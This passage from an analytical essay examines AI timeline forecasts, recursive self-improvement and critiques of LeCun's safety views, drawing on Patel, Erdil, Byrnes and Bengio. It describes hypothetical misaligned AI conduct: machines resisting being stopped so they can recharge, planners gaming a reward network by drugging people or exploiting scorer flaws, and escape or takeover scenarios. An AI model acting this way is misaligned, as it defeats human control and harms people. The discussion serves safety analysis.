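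The year's mathematics persuaded Patel because it suggested to him that AI could take over AI research without being able to learn the way people do. He had not concluded that models now have that ability. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Two people had made the same point about AI research in reply to his 2025 essay. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could match the best people at learning on the job. The other, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, added that automated research might then give AI that ability within the same year.

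Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his median for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will improve AI so fast through software alone that many years of progress happen in months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts this above 50%. Erdil also seems to expect full automation sooner than he once did, since an earlier episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, although a title is only rough evidence of someone's view. In that episode, they compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

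Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, is at the other extreme. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

These estimates aren't independent, because the forecasters read one another and react to the same news, so averaging them wouldn't give a trustworthy result. LeCun also pointed out to Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting machines to overtake people too soon. That history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it gives little support to confident claims that it won't happen soon, particularly after a year in which AI advanced faster in mathematics than many forecasters expected.

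Premise 5 of the inability argument is that no later system will have the missing abilities soon enough to be worth preparing for. Even Erdil's forecast doesn't support this. A median of 2040 means an even chance within about 14 years, and governments plan power stations and pensions over longer periods than that.

### More time and earlier warnings

There is still a decent case for being less worried if scaling fails. People would have longer to work on safety, and they would probably see half-working versions of the missing abilities before the finished ones. Progress would still depend on developers, so they could stop it. And AI that couldn't invent couldn't start improving itself faster than people could follow.

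Extra time is the most solid of these benefits, but there may not be much of it. LeCun has predicted that world models will make language models obsolete by about 2030. World models could do that without matching people in every domain, but his doubts about language models still give little reason to expect decades without major advances. New methods can also spread quickly once they work. LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech system used deep learning within 18 months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition.

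Time also helps only if people use it for safety work. If they relax because language models have hit a limit, and start it only when the next design appears, they may be no better prepared than before.

In 2025, Patel expected plenty of warning. He thought companies would release "a broken early version" of continual learning, because they have a reason to ship any advance quickly. Early warning seems likely for physical skills too, since robots will presumably be bad at tasks like clearing a table for some time before they become good at them.

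But he also described how the last stage could be quick. Copies of one model could work in many different jobs and pool what they learned. If 100,000 copies each worked an eight-hour day, the model would gain 800,000 hours of experience, about 400 years of full-time work for one person. Companies would deploy the model that widely only if an early version were good enough, so there would be some warning, but perhaps not much time between a model that is useful and one that is better than everyone.

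A warning may come from a different ability than the one people are waiting for. Patel was watching for continual learning, and results in mathematics changed his mind instead. People also have to agree on what counts as a warning, but LeCun and Hinton drew opposite lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Whether people would withhold their help

If every new model needs a large staff of engineers, those engineers can refuse to build it. LeCun has relied on a similar argument. According to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he told the BBC that even a highly advanced system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realise a design isn't safe can choose not to build it. He also thinks people will remain the "boss" of AI systems more capable than they are, much as a professor can direct a brilliant student.

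This dependence limits what a system can do on its own. An escaped model that couldn't train a successor would be stuck with the abilities it had, and people could prepare against those. The dependence does much less to prevent companies from building the next system, because every company able to build it would have to hold back. If there were five such companies, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing to build an unsafe design, the chance that all five would refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

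Competition probably makes this worse. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to those that continue, and someone else builds the system anyway, so even a worried company can persuade itself that it should continue. A binding agreement or a law could remove much of this pressure, but the protection would then come from the agreement or law, and the need for engineers would only make it easier to enforce.

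There is some evidence about whether people who could stop helping to build AI do so. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic and OpenAI, saying that staff at the laboratories believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One post can't establish how many of them believe this, but if the description is even roughly right, many worried people are still helping. LeCun thinks that some of this worry is "paranoia". If so, the people who have it have no reason to stop, but then everyone's safety doesn't come from their willingness to stop.

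The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have raised the need to moderate the pace of AI development. LeCun opposed this in Seoul in October, 박 reports. His position is consistent, since he sees no danger that would justify slowing down, but it means he would forgo this precaution for now.

Withholding human help from the next model becomes a less effective way to slow AI development as models do more of the work. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Withholding help also doesn't affect models that people have already trained and copied.

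### Self-improvement without inventive researchers

Runaway self-improvement would need AI that can invent, so it could happen only if premise 1 were false. The mathematics of 2026 makes that premise hard to accept, but Patel makes an argument that would matter even if the premise were partly true. He thinks AI research needs less invention than mathematics does, because a mathematician wants to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. A system that tries known ideas in new combinations could therefore make a lot of progress in AI research.

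Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that the data explained more of the progress in pretraining. In public datasets, the main advances were better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. This work seems to require diligence more than inventiveness.

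Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because a system will find ways to score well without having the ability the score was meant to reflect. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Both are useful, but Wu's objection still has merit, because prediction error doesn't reveal which abilities a model will gain, and GPT-6.2 Astra can master unfamiliar games while still failing many tasks with a simulated robot. Automated research might produce systems that excel at tasks that are easy to score but perform disappointingly on others.

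Even fully automated research might not run away. The possibility Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about is a loop in which AI makes better use of a fixed stock of chips, and the better AI then finds further improvements. Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. It then matters how much harder the next doubling is:

- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75. All the later doublings would fit within 48 months of the start, so progress would explode until it met some physical limit.
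- If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

If AI systems do the research that improves their successors, progress will speed up if each doubling of their research ability takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slow down if it takes more. Nobody knows which is true of AI research. Experiments that need a lot of computing time could also slow progress, however clever the researcher is.

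If language models cannot invent, they are much less likely to cause an intelligence explosion. However, that protection would last only until somebody built a system that could invent. LeCun is trying to build systems that can solve new problems, and his success would end that protection.

### Turbojets in 1930

LeCun mainly argues that it is too early to say how such systems will be made safe, and that this shouldn't alarm anyone. In Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, he compares the question to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets then, he says, just as nobody has invented human-level AI now. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects the same with AI. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes another version of the comparison, in which he describes safety as "a process of iterative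 refinement".

The analogy is right about how most safety engineering works, since nobody can test the turbine blades of an engine that doesn't exist. LeCun also said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that some people imagine developers switching on an untested superintelligence. He compared this to putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight, and he is surely right that it would be stupid.

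The history of the turbojet is less helpful to LeCun. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and his engine first ran in 1937. Someone in 1930 could therefore have asked what would happen if a blade in his design broke off at full speed. Similarly, LeCun published a design for autonomous machine intelligence in 2022, and people can ask safety questions about it now.

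The magazine added a note to LeCun's answer, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. LeCun could reply that early AI failures will be small because early systems will be weak. That has been true so far, but it is a prediction about how failures will grow, which the comparison with jets does not support.

### Objectives built into the machine

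LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that models that produce one token after another are uncontrollable, but he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. He told TIME that designers of later systems should hard-wire objectives into them so that "by construction" they can't produce an output that breaks their guardrails.

This idea suits a machine that plans with a world model. In simplified form, such a machine would choose actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that make the total cost

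C(*s*₁) + C(*s*₂) + … + C(*s*ₙ)

as small as possible, on condition that G(*s*ₜ) ≤ 0 at every step. Here *s*ₜ is the situation the world model predicts after step *t*, C measures how far that situation is from what the designers want, and G is a guardrail that goes above zero when something forbidden happens. A kitchen robot might have a cost for every minute without coffee and a guardrail against moving a knife near a person. It would discard any plan that broke the guardrail, however quickly the plan produced coffee.

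That would improve on fine-tuning, which only makes bad outputs less likely. But the guarantee covers only what the world model predicts and what G measures. If the world model doesn't predict that somebody will walk in, or G doesn't detect a person under a blanket, the robot can satisfy the rule and still hurt someone.

LeCun thinks designing the guardrails is easier than people claim, because it resembles writing laws. The comparison is fair up to a point, since societies do govern people with imperfect rules. But societies also have police and courts, and most people have some sympathy for others even where the law has a gap.

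Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, examined how the 2022 design would supply something like that sympathy. His *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) focuses on LeCun's Intrinsic Cost module, a fixed program that measures the machine's "discomfort". LeCun suggests it could include pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure at seeing people happy.

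Byrnes thinks some of these drives would work against human control. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. Leaving out hunger and pain wouldn't solve the problem, because a system may need curiosity to learn at all, and goals such as designing a better solar cell can also make gaining power useful.

Byrnes then tries to work out how to build the social drives, which LeCun's paper covers in only a few phrases. Designers could have people label video frames for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze that network inside the module. Byrnes points out that a robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them a constant supply of heroin, so that they thank it deliriously. It could also discover that certain odd textures in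 a film make the network wrongly give a high score.

This is harder to fix than an ordinary bug because the planner searches for whatever scores well. Suppose the scoring network wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. A planner that considers a billion harmful plans will find about 1,000 that the network approves, and it will choose one of them if it outscores the honest alternatives. The critic, which learns to estimate a plan's future cost, is a second source of error because it has to judge plans unlike any it has learned from.

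Byrnes admits that he had to guess how LeCun would implement the idea. One commenter objected that the module would take in the world model's representations rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that people would then have to label representations they can't easily interpret, and that these would keep changing as the machine learned while the module stayed fixed. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the design that might meet his objections. One idea in the discussion under Byrnes's post was to let the world model change very slowly, perhaps over five years or more, so that people could keep up with it. That might help, but the machine would lose much of the quick learning LeCun wants.

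His objection doesn't show that the problem can't be solved. He thinks kind people are decent evidence that a solution exists, though not proof, because kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other people. He also doesn't directly address LeCun's later emphasis on hard guardrails, which could rule out the heroin plan if someone had thought to forbid it. But designers can't list every such plan in advance, and LeCun hasn't shown how a general rule would cover them.

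Byrnes argues that safety needs more than a sketch, even if the other parts of a position paper don't. If someone proposed to create a new intelligent species but had only a few sentences on whether it would care about people, he would want the rest of the project to stop until they had settled that question. The order of the work matters because LeCun believes in publishing research, so instructions for building capable machines could become public before anyone knows how to make them kind.

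### Learning alone and staying under control

Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, warn of a tension between adaptability and controllability, because the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to the aims people intended. They suggest ways to audit and intervene in System M, the part that would control the machine's learning.

The paper calls a second danger "alignment hacking". Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but day to day they pursue substitutes such as play and exploration, and these can go wrong, as in addiction. A machine that learns from curiosity or another internal signal might go wrong similarly, which is close to Byrnes's worry. The paper calls the alignment of such systems "of paramount importance". That is hard to reconcile with having no concerns at all, unless the systems are so far off that the problem can wait.

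Fixed weights, one of the limits that LeCun criticises in language models, help with safety because the deployed model is the same one the developer tested. If a model learned from every customer, it might become thousands of different models within three months, all of them untested. People may well decide that a machine that learns is worth this risk. But if the inability to learn keeps current models safe, as the inability argument claims, then LeCun's programme would deliberately remove that protection.

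### Preparing without knowing the date

Yoshua Bengio agrees with much of what sceptics believe about current models. In 2023 he said they were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but that more advanced versions could become "catastrophic" and that there was "too much uncertainty" about where AI would be in a few years, Digital Trends reports. His argument depends on how wide the range of plausible dates for such systems is, so a distant median forecast doesn't refute it.

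When to start safety research also depends on how long it takes. Suppose that making a new kind of system safe takes eight years, and that a promising design appears in 2032 and reaches the market in 2036. If researchers start in 2026, they will finish in 2034, two years before the release, provided that much of their early work carries over to the new design. If they wait for the design, they will finish in 2040, four years after the release. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2060, starting early will have wasted some effort on ideas that went out of date, but that loss is small compared with being late for a system that could cause an existential catastrophe.

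Although Patel was sceptical about dates, he told readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025 that it still made sense to prepare for dangerous superintelligence in 2028, because his range of estimates was so wide. Bengio acted on his own advice that month by launching LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, to develop an honest AI that could serve as a guardrail for other systems. AMI Labs raised about 26 times as much in its first round.

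Preparing by doing research is different from preparing by making laws, and LeCun's objection to early laws is better than his objection to early worry. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* reports his argument that regulating AI for existential risk now would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flew. Legislators who don't know how later systems will be designed may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a law that covered only the largest training runs would miss a small but capable world model, the kind of system LeCun hopes to build. Complicated rules also favour companies that can afford the lawyers. LeCun adds that secrecy would slow research, presumably including research on safety.

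This is a good argument against detailed technical rules for machines that don't exist. It is much weaker against rules that don't depend on the design, such as a duty to report serious incidents or to let outsiders test a system before release. The mid-1920s are an awkward choice of date for this argument, because in 1926 the United States passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced pilot licences, aircraft inspections and official accident investigations. The Act predated jet aircraft, but when jet airliners arrived in the 1950s, the country already had people doing this work.
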